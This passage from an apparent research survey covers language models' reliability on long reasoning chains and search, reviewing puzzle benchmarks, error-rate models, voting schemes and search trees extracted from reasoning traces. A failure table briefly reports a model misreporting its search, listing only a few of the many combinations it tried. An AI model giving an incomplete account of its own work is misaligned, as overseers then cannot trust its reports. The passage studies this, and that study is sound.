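Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asked them to turn it into a different order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. The models had to write out the list after every swap, and any sequence that reached the target counted. In a second condition, they could call a program that finds the shortest solution by breadth-first search. GPT-4o's results show the pattern:

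| Depth | In text | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The "deterministic horizon" of the title is the depth at which a model's accuracy in text falls below 50%. It was 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B (the weakest model), 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 31 for o3-mini (the strongest). On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% in text and 76% to 94% with the solver. Horizons were in a similar range on seven other tasks, including tracing variables through Python code and planning database queries.

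The solver comparison favors tools because the model only had to pass the two lists to a finished program and copy out the answer. Its remaining failures came from formatting and copying. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what tools add, and it doesn't measure how well these models write their own search programs.

The text condition also doesn't require any search, although the researchers describe it that way. The smallest number of swaps needed equals the number of pairs that are in the wrong order, so swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order is always a step along a shortest route. To turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a model can swap the 3 with the 1 and then with the 2. It never has to try alternatives or backtrack, which a real search would require. The experiment therefore measures state tracking over a long series of obvious moves.

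The horizon is a rough measure. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons could be higher with more effort. Llama 3.3 70B had a horizon of 28 steps and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 27, yet Llama solved only 25% of the deeper puzzles, while Opus solved 35%.

### An error rate that rises with position

GPT-4o's accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, so Guo and colleagues let the rate rise along the chain. They assume that the chance of an error at step i, if all earlier steps are correct, is a + b×i. For GPT-4o, the best fit is a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, which gives an error rate of 2.1% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth.

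The chance of getting m steps right is the product of the chances for each step. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the product is at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of the m error rates. The constant parts add up to a×m, and the rising parts add up to b×(1 + 2 + … + m), which is b×m(m+1)/2. So:

```
P(all m steps right) ≤ exp(−a×m) × exp(−b×m(m+1)/2)
```

The first factor is what a constant error rate would give. The second contains the square of m, so it hardly matters in short chains and dominates in long ones:

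| Steps | Constant part | Rising part | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 22 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

At 30 steps, the rise in the error rate lowers the chance of success from 55% to 34%, which is what GPT-4o scored at that depth. If the required reliability is 95% instead of 50%, the horizon is only about two steps.

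The match at 30 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted a and b to the same accuracy figures. Stronger evidence is that a constant error rate explains 71% of the variance in those figures, against 89% for a rising one. But deeper puzzles also tend to have longer lists, since a list of 8 items never needs more than 28 swaps. Longer lists are harder to copy at every step, which could look like an error rate that rises with position. The researchers found similar horizons on some tasks with a state of fixed size, but a similar horizon can occur without a rising error rate.

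Other measurements disagree about whether the error rate rises with length. Chapra and colleagues found that a constant rate explained more than 90% of the variance on their grid and variable tasks, though they did not formally compare it with a rising rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested long runs of repetitive, fully determined predictions and found that errors built up faster than a constant rate allows. Accuracy dropped sharply between 10 and 300 items, far too early for the context window to be the cause. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue against multiplying a fixed error rate per token. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. This is a good objection for ordinary prose, but a search trace consists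 largely of numbers copied from earlier states, so the proportion of tokens that depend on earlier text is probably much higher.

### Why later steps go wrong more often

Later steps might be harder because the text is longer or because it contains more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes with a task in which a model looks up words in a list and adds the number beside each one to a running total. Each request included the words to look up, so the model didn't need to plan. Models that answered without reasoning almost always got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth.

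The researchers then rewrote the history the models saw. When they corrected every earlier total, the smaller models still got worse by turn 100, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When they inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell for models of every size, and it fell further with more errors. Guo's group found a similar dependence in its permutation traces, where the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

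Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected by the wrong totals. However, each turn began a new chain-of-thought, and the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text. In a written search, mistakes are in the same chain-of-thought as the next step, so this result doesn't show that a reasoning model can ignore mistakes in its current chain-of-thought.

Deleting the history doesn't always help, because a model may need it as memory. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had to compute an MD5 checksum, the output of a fixed procedure for scrambling data, through 196 tool calls, each depending on the last. The model kept track throughout when its reasoning stayed in the context, but its success rate fell sharply when that reasoning was missing.

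### Testing the architectural ceiling

Guo and colleagues argue that the horizon comes from the transformer's design, so training cannot move it far. Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B (continuing its training) on 5,000 shortest solutions with every intermediate list written out. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of up to ten swaps, but by only 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one point across the twelve models, and telling a model the exact number of swaps raised it by 4 to 7 points.

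The group proposes that the error rate rises because attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, so the model retrieves the current state less precisely. Their calculations support this only weakly. They estimate that attention in one layer can carry at most about 18,000 bits, based on an outside guess at GPT-4o's architecture. The order of a 16-item list takes only 44 bits, so they accept that total capacity is not the limit. They also measured attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads, in five open models. It rose with each step and was associated with lower accuracy, but the rise accounts for only about 11% of the fitted growth in the error rate. They attribute the other 89% to declining attention to the tokens that record the state, which they did not measure separately.

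The horizon also grew with network width, from 19 or 20 in the two smallest open models to 28 in the two largest. The researchers acknowledge that a rule based on total parameter count fits those four points at least as well.

Fine-tuning one small model on 5,000 examples is weak evidence for a limit on all transformers. Bhatia's small 15-puzzle network tracked the board through as many as 88 moves, well past the ceiling of about 30 steps, although on a different puzzle. The fine-tuning result more plausibly reflects a limit on how much a little extra training can improve a general-purpose model.

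### Longer horizons in newer models

The newest of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, and no one appears to have published horizons on these puzzles for the models of late 2026. Other tasks suggest that the horizon moves a great deal from one model to the next. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many look-ups and additions a model could do in one answer while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. The last column below converts each result into an error rate, assuming that it is constant:

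| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

At GPT-5's error rate on addition, a model would have an 86% chance of getting through the 1,464 states of four-number Countdown without an error, and a 0.2% chance of getting through the 58,600 states of the five-number game. These estimates are optimistic because adding numbers is easier than searching. Each step in a puzzle depends on all the steps before it, but a model can add a long list in separate groups and combine the subtotals.

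A model can also fail by running out of tokens, even if its error rate is low. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark of state tracking in very long inputs, found that many models worked through the operations one by one until they used up their token budget.

### Chains that the model has to find

In the experiments described so far, the next step was given or obvious. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem in which the model must find the chain. The prompt lists statements that certain variables are equal, such as a = b and b = c, and asks whether two of the variables must be equal. This is reachability in an undirected graph. The depth is the number of statements in the shortest chain connecting the two variables. The largest problems in the main test had 144 variables.

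DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong on about 4% of the pairs joined by a single statement, 58% of those needing two statements and 85% of those needing three. Every pair joined by a chain is equal, so an error rate of 85% means that the model usually answered no. The reasoning models did far better, even at the hardest setting with 144 variables, where DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and GPT-5-mini were wrong on about 1% of questions and an updated DeepSeek-R1 on 3.4%.

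R1's error rate still rose with depth, from about 0.04% at three statements to 0.78% at seven. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to errors multiplying along the chain, but the increase is too large for that. When errors are this rare, a constant rate per statement makes the total nearly proportional to length, so it should have little more than doubled between three and seven statements, but it rose about twentyfold.

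Searching may be part of the explanation. R1 did worst when each variable appeared in only about one or two statements. With fewer statements, most variables are unconnected, and with many more, a short chain joins almost any pair. In between, the chains are long, and a model following one has to explore and abandon side branches, so a deeper problem takes more work than the chain alone. If so, measurements on tasks with a known next step underestimate how fast errors grow in search.

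*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open models on chains that required no search. The rules, of the form "if A then B", led in a single line from a known fact to the question. Most models stayed nearly perfect up to 128 rules, in sharp contrast to the results on chains that models have to find. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could succeed without following the chain.

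### A million steps without an error

Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The accuracy of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* collapsed at seven or eight disks, but Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. They used a separate model call for each move, which *LEAD* calls atomic decomposition. Each call received the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. A program passed that position to the next call.

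The system corrected errors by voting. For every move, it sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability p<sup>k</sup>/(p<sup>k</sup> + (1−p)<sup>k</sup>), where k is the required lead. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves has essentially no chance of finishing a million moves without voting. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

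Voting fails if the samples all make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two independent runs never erred on the same move, but the full run had some moves with unusually high error rates, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were often a sign of confusion.

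Making only one move per call matters as much as voting. If each call made several moves, two samples would have to agree on all of them, and the computation needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Sinha's group found that voting on complete answers brought only marginal gains. Because each call started with a fresh, short text, the error rate stayed roughly constant as the puzzle grew, whereas GPT-4o's appeared to rise along its permutation chains.

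### What voting cannot supply

Meyerson's team put the strategy in the prompt because they wanted to test execution. The strategy determines every move, so each call has exactly one right answer, which voting can identify. Some parts of a search also have only one right answer, such as working out the result of a move or checking whether a position is the goal, and voting could make them very reliable.

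Voting would help a model choose a branch only if the model usually preferred a good move. Several moves may be reasonable, and if most samples prefer one that leads to a dead end, voting selects it more consistently. A call given only the current position also has no record of what the search has already tried, which is probably one reason GPT-5-Thinking failed every 8-puzzle when it picked one move per call. A search split into single calls would need a program to keep the frontier and the visited set. Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks where the model must devise its own strategy to future work.

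## What reasoning traces show about how models search

Unlike a success rate, a reasoning trace often shows whether a model lost track of the position, looked in the wrong place, or found the answer and then discarded it, if researchers can work out which states the model considered and in what order. Since 2025, several groups have turned traces into search trees or similar structures to find out where searches go wrong.

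### From free text to a search tree

A model playing Countdown with 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10 might write: "Maybe 2×5, that's 10, but there's still the 3, so 13 or 7, no. 2+3 is 5, and 5 more makes 10." A reader can draw this as a tree:

```
[2, 3, 5]
 ├── 2×5 → [3, 10]
 │     ├── 13   rejected
 │     └── 7    rejected
 └── 2+3 → [5, 5]
       └── 10   goal
```

To draw the search tree, the reader has to see that 13 and 7 are two moves from the same state, that "no" rejects both, and that "2+3" starts again from the original numbers, although the text never mentions going back.

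A program that looks for fixed patterns cannot reliably identify the moves a model considered in a reasoning trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tried one on traces from a board game. It picked up 18.1 squares per trace, whereas a human annotator found 6.3 considered moves. The other squares mostly came from passages describing the board.

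Researchers therefore usually give the job to another language model. Chen's group had GPT-5 read each trace and return a nested list of moves, with each reply placed inside the move it answers. The group told it to include only moves named in the text. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly 75% of the time. When the two trees differed, it was typically by one move.

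In *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels each step of the trace with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming something or closing a branch. An ordinary program then applies those operations to a tree, so the same labels always produce the same tree. The program can also check each state against the rules of the puzzle and so determine whether a branch that the model abandoned could still have led to a solution. *ReJump* (2025) stores the tree separately from the path the model took through it, so that each return to an earlier point becomes a labelled jump. It counts a jump as backtracking only if the text explicitly gives up a line of thought.

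### What an extracted tree leaves out

The developers of the leading closed models return only summaries of the reasoning, and these can omit whole branches. Chen's group left out 13 of its 27 models for this reason, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most detailed evidence about search therefore comes from open-weight models, which are usually weaker.

A complete trace can also leave out part of the search, because a model can reject a move without mentioning it. This may matter more in newer models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) found that on mathematics, GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning with less branching than other leading models and omits elementary steps. A small tree could therefore mean that a model searched little or that it wrote down little of its search.

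A model could also settle on a move early and then write an analysis that has no effect on it. Researchers can test this by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes, as Chen's group did.

### Types of failure

Lu and colleagues, who define systematic exploration as requiring legal steps, a goal and no waste, also classified the ways models fall short of it. They tested six models, the strongest being OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on eight tasks ranging from counting letters to the 24 Game (Countdown with a target of 24). They presented the work in a workshop position paper, which argues for a view as well as reporting results.

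| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving the state space | Counting a letter in an 80-character text, a model carried on to position 94 |
| Skipping a region | A model took a list of 30 numbers for 29, and so never examined the last group of five |
| Backtracking to the wrong state | A model listing permutations repeated some branches and missed others |
| Revisiting states | A model worked out 12+13−8+2=19 several times in one game |
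| Looping | A model went round the same two failed ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens |
| Using a stale state | A model grouping points into clusters reused points it had already merged elsewhere |
| Miscalculating | A model factorising a large number got a division wrong |
| Misreporting the search | Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in the 24 Game, then listed only a few of them |

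These individual cases do not show how common each failure is. Lu and colleagues avoided the extraction problem by prescribing a format that a program could check, with one line for each state and each return. But the prompt let the model think freely first and asked for the formatted trace in its answer. The program therefore checked the model's own account of its search, and the last row of the table shows that such an account can be badly incomplete.

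Other researchers have found the same failures. *SokoBench* (2026) tested models on Sokoban puzzles set in corridors, where the state space is almost a straight line. The models still looped and wrote down positions that the rules make impossible. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted loops, defined as repeated returns to a starting point the model had already rejected, in failed attempts at the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. With random sampling, 48% of the failed traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained a loop, compared with 38% for a related 7-billion-parameter model. When the models always chose the most likely token, the figures were 83% and 52%.

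### Which failures cost the answer

The most conspicuous failures are not necessarily the most damaging. Li and colleagues measured the damage in traces from Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, as it solved 24 Games, logic-grid puzzles and planning problems. The token limit was 8,192 for each of the first two tasks and 16,000 for planning. For each type of failure, they calculated how much of the trace went into the part of the search that the failure opened up. They also compared traces with and without the failure, matched by task and length. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a wrong answer were twice as high in traces with the failure.

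| Failure | Tokens spent as a result (median share of trace) | Odds ratio of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a known result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Abandoning a branch that could succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Rejecting a good branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Deriving something the established results don't allow | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Committing to an answer that contradicts earlier results | 4.9% | 10.12 |

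Repetition made almost no difference to the answer. Leaving a good branch wasted much of the trace, but the model usually found another route or came back. False steps did more harm because the model's checks seldom caught them, and it then built its answer on them. In the 24 Game, a typical failed trace contained a correct solution, but the model submitted an impossible one. These are associations, and hard problems may cause more errors of every kind. They still suggest that, at least on small puzzles, mistakes in working out states mattered more for this model than failing to track visited states.

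Li and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of treating words like "alternatively" as signs that a model is giving up too soon. About half of the switches flagged this way left a branch that the checking program had already ruled out, so the model was right to leave. Their own method also had trouble identifying premature abandonment. Human experts agreed with only 32% of its flags for this, against 78% of its flags for unsupported steps. Experts found it hard to tell from the text whether an abandoned branch could still have succeeded, so the table's estimate of the harm from abandonment is less certain than its estimate for false steps.

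### Why easy tests hide skipped branches

A skipped branch leaves no mark in the text, and a model can skip many without failing, as long as there are other solutions. Lu and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. They imagined a depth-first search of a tree in which each state has two moves, with m solutions among the states at depth d. A perfect searcher always finds one. A careless searcher keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each choice, so its chance of reaching one particular solution is q multiplied by itself d−1 times. It fails only if it misses all m solutions:

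```
P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m
```

The table shows the result for a searcher that keeps the right branch 95% of the time.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

When a problem has ten solutions, this searcher succeeds almost every time up to depth 20 and 92% of the time at depth 30. At depth 100 it succeeds only 6% of the time, although it is equally careless at every depth. When there is only one solution, its carelessness is already obvious at depth 10. A benchmark whose problems have many solutions can therefore hide poor search until the problems become much deeper.

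The exact numbers depend on two assumptions. The formula treats the ten solutions as independent, which can overstate the chance of finding one. Solutions close together in the tree share most of their path, so one skipped branch can remove several at once. If all ten shared nearly the whole path, the chance at depth 30 would be close to 0.23 instead of 0.92. The formula also assumes that every skipped branch is one that leads to a solution, which can understate the chance. If the searcher instead skips one of the two branches at random 5% of the time, half of those omissions are harmless, so q is 0.975 and the chance at depth 100 is 57%. The sharp drop then comes at about twice the depth.

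The formula also assumes unlimited time, so it shows only the effect of skipping branches. A tree of depth 30 has over a billion end states, and a written search would run out of tokens long before visiting them all. The formula's accuracy curve stays flat and then falls steeply, which resembles the curve that small random errors produce on Tower of Hanoi. The shape of an accuracy curve is therefore not enough to tell skipped branches from copying errors.

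Lu and colleagues measured skipping more directly by asking models to list every distinct ordering of a set of numbers that includes repeats. The numbers 1, 3 and 1, for example, can be ordered as 1-1-3, 1-3-1 or 3-1-1. Every ordering is a goal and a lucky guess finds only one, so the share that a model lists measures how much of the tree it covered. All six models covered a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and coverage fell faster for the smaller models.

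This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 did not enumerate systematically, but the three smallest could write at most 32,768 tokens. At 20 tokens per ordering, that is room for about 1,600 orderings, before counting any reasoning, so their coverage of longer lists would fall even if they searched perfectly.

### Looking ahead without using it

In a game against an opponent, a player also has to consider the opponent's replies. Chen and colleagues studied four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose it because it is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good play. Twenty-seven models played a tournament in which each pair met four times. The analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking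 and GPT-OSS-120B.

The models rarely looked far ahead. The longest line of play in a trace averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model, with each player's move counted separately. An average of 1 means that the model listed its own possible moves without considering any reply. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, and that better players look further. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred human depth from the moves people chose, while the figure for models counts only what they wrote.

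To find out whether the models used the lookahead they did write, Chen's group compared two imaginary players. Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. Move A leads to a position worth 5, but the trace also mentions a reply that reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the best reply reduces it to 1. A player that uses the whole tree assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it chooses B. A shortsighted player looks only at the position right after its own move, so it chooses A.

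The researchers fitted both players to each model's actual choices, using the tree extracted from each trace. The shortsighted player predicted the choices better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two predicted the model's move correctly, it was the shortsighted player 1,236 times and the other 512 times. A third player could give deeper moves any weight between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model.

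That last result depends partly on how the researchers score positions. When they repeated the analysis with a more general scoring rule, the best weight was still zero for ten models, but it was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Some models therefore probably use their lookahead to some extent, although the shortsighted player still won for every model.

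### Removing paragraphs from the reasoning

The fitted players show what correlates with a model's choice, but not what causes it. To test for causes, Chen's group had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of three models' traces with the move it concerned and how far ahead it looked. They then deleted parts of each trace, gave the model the edited version as its own reasoning, and had it choose a move immediately.

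| Paragraphs removed | Moves that changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything on the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything on the most-discussed other move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and everything on the chosen move except paragraphs that look one move ahead | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
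| The same, but also keeping paragraphs on the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The text does influence the choice, because deleting the discussion of a move often made the models choose another. But they still picked the same move in 40% to 68% of cases after the deletion, so they could often find it again from the board and the rest of the text. Restoring the paragraphs about the move itself was almost enough to bring back the original choice, and also restoring the opponent's replies added little.

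A restored paragraph may end with a verdict, such as "this move is strong", that the model reached by looking further ahead, in which case the deeper analysis would still influence the choice. The test cannot exclude this, but the results from the fitted players make it less likely. If the verdicts summed up the deeper lines, the player that uses the whole tree should have predicted the models' moves better.

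### Why more search still helps

Chen and colleagues also found that models that built larger search trees won more often, both across all models and within families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two effort settings with the same weights, built larger trees and won more games at high effort. More search therefore helped, even though the models mostly ignored what they found beyond the first move.

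The explanation is breadth, because a model that considers eight candidate moves is less likely to overlook the best one than a model that considers three, even if it evaluates each only briefly. When the researchers used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth predicted them and depth did not improve the prediction. This cannot rule out a small benefit from depth, because there were so few models and broader searches also tended to be deeper. Changing the effort setting is also an imperfect experiment, because it lengthens the whole trace, including the part where the model scans the board for threats.

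This style of play suits four-in-a-row, where many threats are visible immediately, but not sliding-tile puzzles, where the solution may be 20 moves away and some necessary moves seem to undo progress.

### Go problems with and without candidate moves

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 600 life-and-death problems, which Go players use for practice. Each problem asks for the move that saves or kills a group of stones, and that move has to work against every reply. In one version, the model chose from four possible first moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself. An answer counted as correct if the first move was right, so a model could score without working out the rest of the sequence.

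They compared the models with two programs, each limited to 200 simulated lines of play per problem. One was a plain Monte Carlo tree search, which explores by playing out random continuations. The other was KataGo, a strong Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search.

| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
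| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 17% | 34% | 5% |
| Monte Carlo search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on easy problems with four options to choose from and 19% on hard problems without options. Without the options, its score on easy problems fell 15 points. Moving to hard problems while keeping the options lowered it by 47 points. Random guessing among the four options is right about 27% of the time, because some lists contain more than one good move. Every language model scored between 26% and 34% on hard problems with options, little or no better than guessing, so these scores overstate what the models could do. KataGo scored 58%, so guided search can solve many of these problems.

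Bai and colleagues conclude that the best language models remain far behind KataGo, which is true in three of their four comparisons. On easy problems without options, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% to KataGo's 49%. KataGo plays to win the whole game, so it may have chosen a move elsewhere on the board. Language models recognise which problem they are meant to solve, an advantage unrelated to search.

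### Measuring where the effort goes

To study the process as well as the answers, Bai's group had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert the traces into trees. Two experts checked 300 of these and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the feature they were checking. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trees come from summaries of its reasoning. The group then calculated a search-efficiency score out of 100, which has three parts:

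- Half of the score is the share of the tree that lies under the correct first move.
- Three-tenths depends on whether the model examined the correct move first.
- One-fifth depends on how early the correct move came in the order of candidates.

Suppose a model examines three first moves and spends half of the tree on the second, which is correct. It gets 25 points for the first part, none for the second and 13 for the third, a total of 38. If it had taken the correct move first and changed nothing else, it would have scored 75.

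The score thus depends heavily on guessing well at the start. A model that examined the correct move last, after refuting every alternative, would score poorly even though its search was systematic. The score helps show whether a model has a good heuristic, but not whether it explores thoroughly.

A reasoning trace can still show that a model lacks a heuristic. A model that took four options in random order and spent equal effort on each would average 32.5 points. On hard problems with options, the nine language models scored between 31.3 and 36.5, so they spread their effort almost as if they had no idea which move was best. KataGo scored 57. On easy problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 47 and Kimi-K2.5 reached 40, so the models did have some sense of where to look on those.

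Bai and colleagues also examined wrong answers by hand. The most common problems were never entering the correct branch, accepting a line that a good reply would refute, and losing track of the stones or their coordinates. When the researchers turned a board upside down, the models gave the equivalent answer only 60% of the time. This points to the same weakness in reading positions, though each model was tested on just ten problems.

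### Logic grids

Logic puzzles need less guessing than Go, because most steps follow from the clues. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 types of grid puzzle in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, which includes the GPT-5 puzzle results described earlier. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of trivial boards, 69.5% of easy boards, 58.1% of normal boards and 5.7% of hard boards. The other three models solved at most 1% of the hard boards. Kimi K2 used nearly six times as many tokens on hard boards as on trivial ones.

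For three models with open traces, the researchers extracted graphs of claims instead of search trees. Each node is a statement, such as "this cell is empty", and each arrow points from a statement to another that the model deduced from it. GPT-5.2 extracted the statements, GPT-5-mini linked them, and a program checked most of the statements against the solution. The links are less reliable than the statements. Of 200 links that the researchers checked by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked one of the premises.

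The graphs show how focused the reasoning was. The researchers imagine that a fixed quantity flows through the graph, beginning at the statements that the model didn't deduce and dividing equally wherever several arrows leave a statement. If the flow concentrates on a few statements, the reasoning was focused. If it spreads thinly over many, the model was wandering. They measure the spread by entropy, H, which is larger when the flow is more even. With V statements in the graph and C in the bare solution, the efficiency is:

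```
efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)
```

Efficiency is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over every statement and 1 when it is as concentrated as an even flow over only the solution's statements. For example, suppose a trace contains 100 statements and the solution needs 10. If the flow is as spread out as an even flow over 50 statements, efficiency is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3.

The detailed analysis covers only Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees so that no two tents touch. Among 85 solved boards, efficiency had almost no relation to the length of the trace. Longer traces mostly contained more checking. The researchers then compared ten failed traces with 35 correct ones on boards of the same sizes:

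| Average per trace | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 168 | 256 |
| Width of the graph | 113 | 195 |
| Correct statements | 90% | 78% |
| Position of first error (0 = start, 1 = end of the deepest chain) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency | 0.127 | 0.055 |

The failed traces went wrong earlier and wandered more. Ten failures on one type of puzzle are a small sample, and it is unclear whether the wandering caused the errors. An early mistake creates contradictions that the model then has to explore, so the errors could just as easily have caused the wandering.

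### Where the studies agree

The studies of Go and logic grids both found that failed traces go wrong early. In Go, the model often never starts on the correct move. In Tents, the first false statement in a failed trace comes about half as far into the reasoning as it does in a correct one. Generating more tokens does not easily repair an early error. Li and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-8B seldom detected false steps afterwards in the 24 Game and in planning.

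Berdoz and colleagues found that longer traces contained a lower share of correct statements, while Chen's group found that more search won more games. The results differ because the groups made different comparisons. Within a set of puzzles, the longest traces come from the hardest boards, where the model is most likely to fail anyway. Comparing GPT-OSS-120B at two effort settings on the same game is a better test of whether extra search helps, and in that comparison it did.

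The same reasoning partly explains why considering more moves helped models win at four-in-a-row but was associated with failure in Tents, though the games also differ. Four-in-a-row has up to 36 legal moves, and the rules don't single out any of them, so considering more candidates makes an oversight less likely. A Tents board has one solution that follows from the clues, so a wide graph usually means that the model has stopped deducing and started guessing.

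The evidence on whether repeated states harm search is more divided. Lu and colleagues treat them as a central symptom of wandering, and small models that always choose the most likely token can loop until they run out of tokens. But Li found that an ordinary repetition took up a fraction of a percent of the trace and had no clear effect on the answer. The harm probably grows with the size of the search. In a game with a few dozen states, revisiting one wastes a line or two, while in the 8-puzzle, where most moves lead to a position already seen, a searcher without a visited set would use most of its tokens on repeats.

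## Experiments that take the search out of the text

A trace can show where a written search went wrong without showing why. A model that returns to the wrong state may have lost track of a sound plan, or it may never have had one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by having something other than the model carry out the steps of the search. If the model then succeeds, it understood the problem and went wrong in writing out the search. If it still fails, keeping better track of the search would not have been enough.

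The most complete way to take the search out of the text is to have the model write a program and a computer run it. The model then only has to specify correctly what a state contains, which moves are legal and what counts as a goal.

### Text and code on the same problems

Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Labyrinth*, built SearchBench, a set of 1,107 search problems of 11 types. They changed the rules of familiar puzzles so that models could not recall a solution. In one problem, the model gets a list of 36 coins, each with a tax, and must choose coins that add up to 229 while keeping the total tax as low as possible. The order matters too, because a coin smaller than the one before it must have an even value, and any other coin an odd value.

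The table gives the share of problems for which GPT-4, the strongest model tested, produced a legal solution that reached the goal.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, with four worked examples | 1.4% |
| Writing a program, no examples | 11.7% |
| Writing a program, with four example programs | about 17% |
| The same, in two stages, with retries | 57.1% |

The example programs solved unrelated problems with A*, a search method that always extends the path whose cost so far plus estimated cost to the goal is lowest. In the two-stage method, GPT-4 first wrote a general program for the type of problem, then a separate part that loaded the numbers for the particular case. The researchers asked for a new program whenever the code crashed or returned something other than a list of the right kind of items. These checks did not test whether the answer was correct.

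GPT-4 solved almost none of these problems in text, and simply allowing it to write code helped little, so its failures in text were not all errors in carrying out the search. The later rise to 57% came from showing the model how to organise a search program and discarding programs that did not work. With this help, GPT-4 could describe more than half of the problems correctly, but it still failed on the other 43% even though a computer ran the search.

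### A program and the trace it replaces

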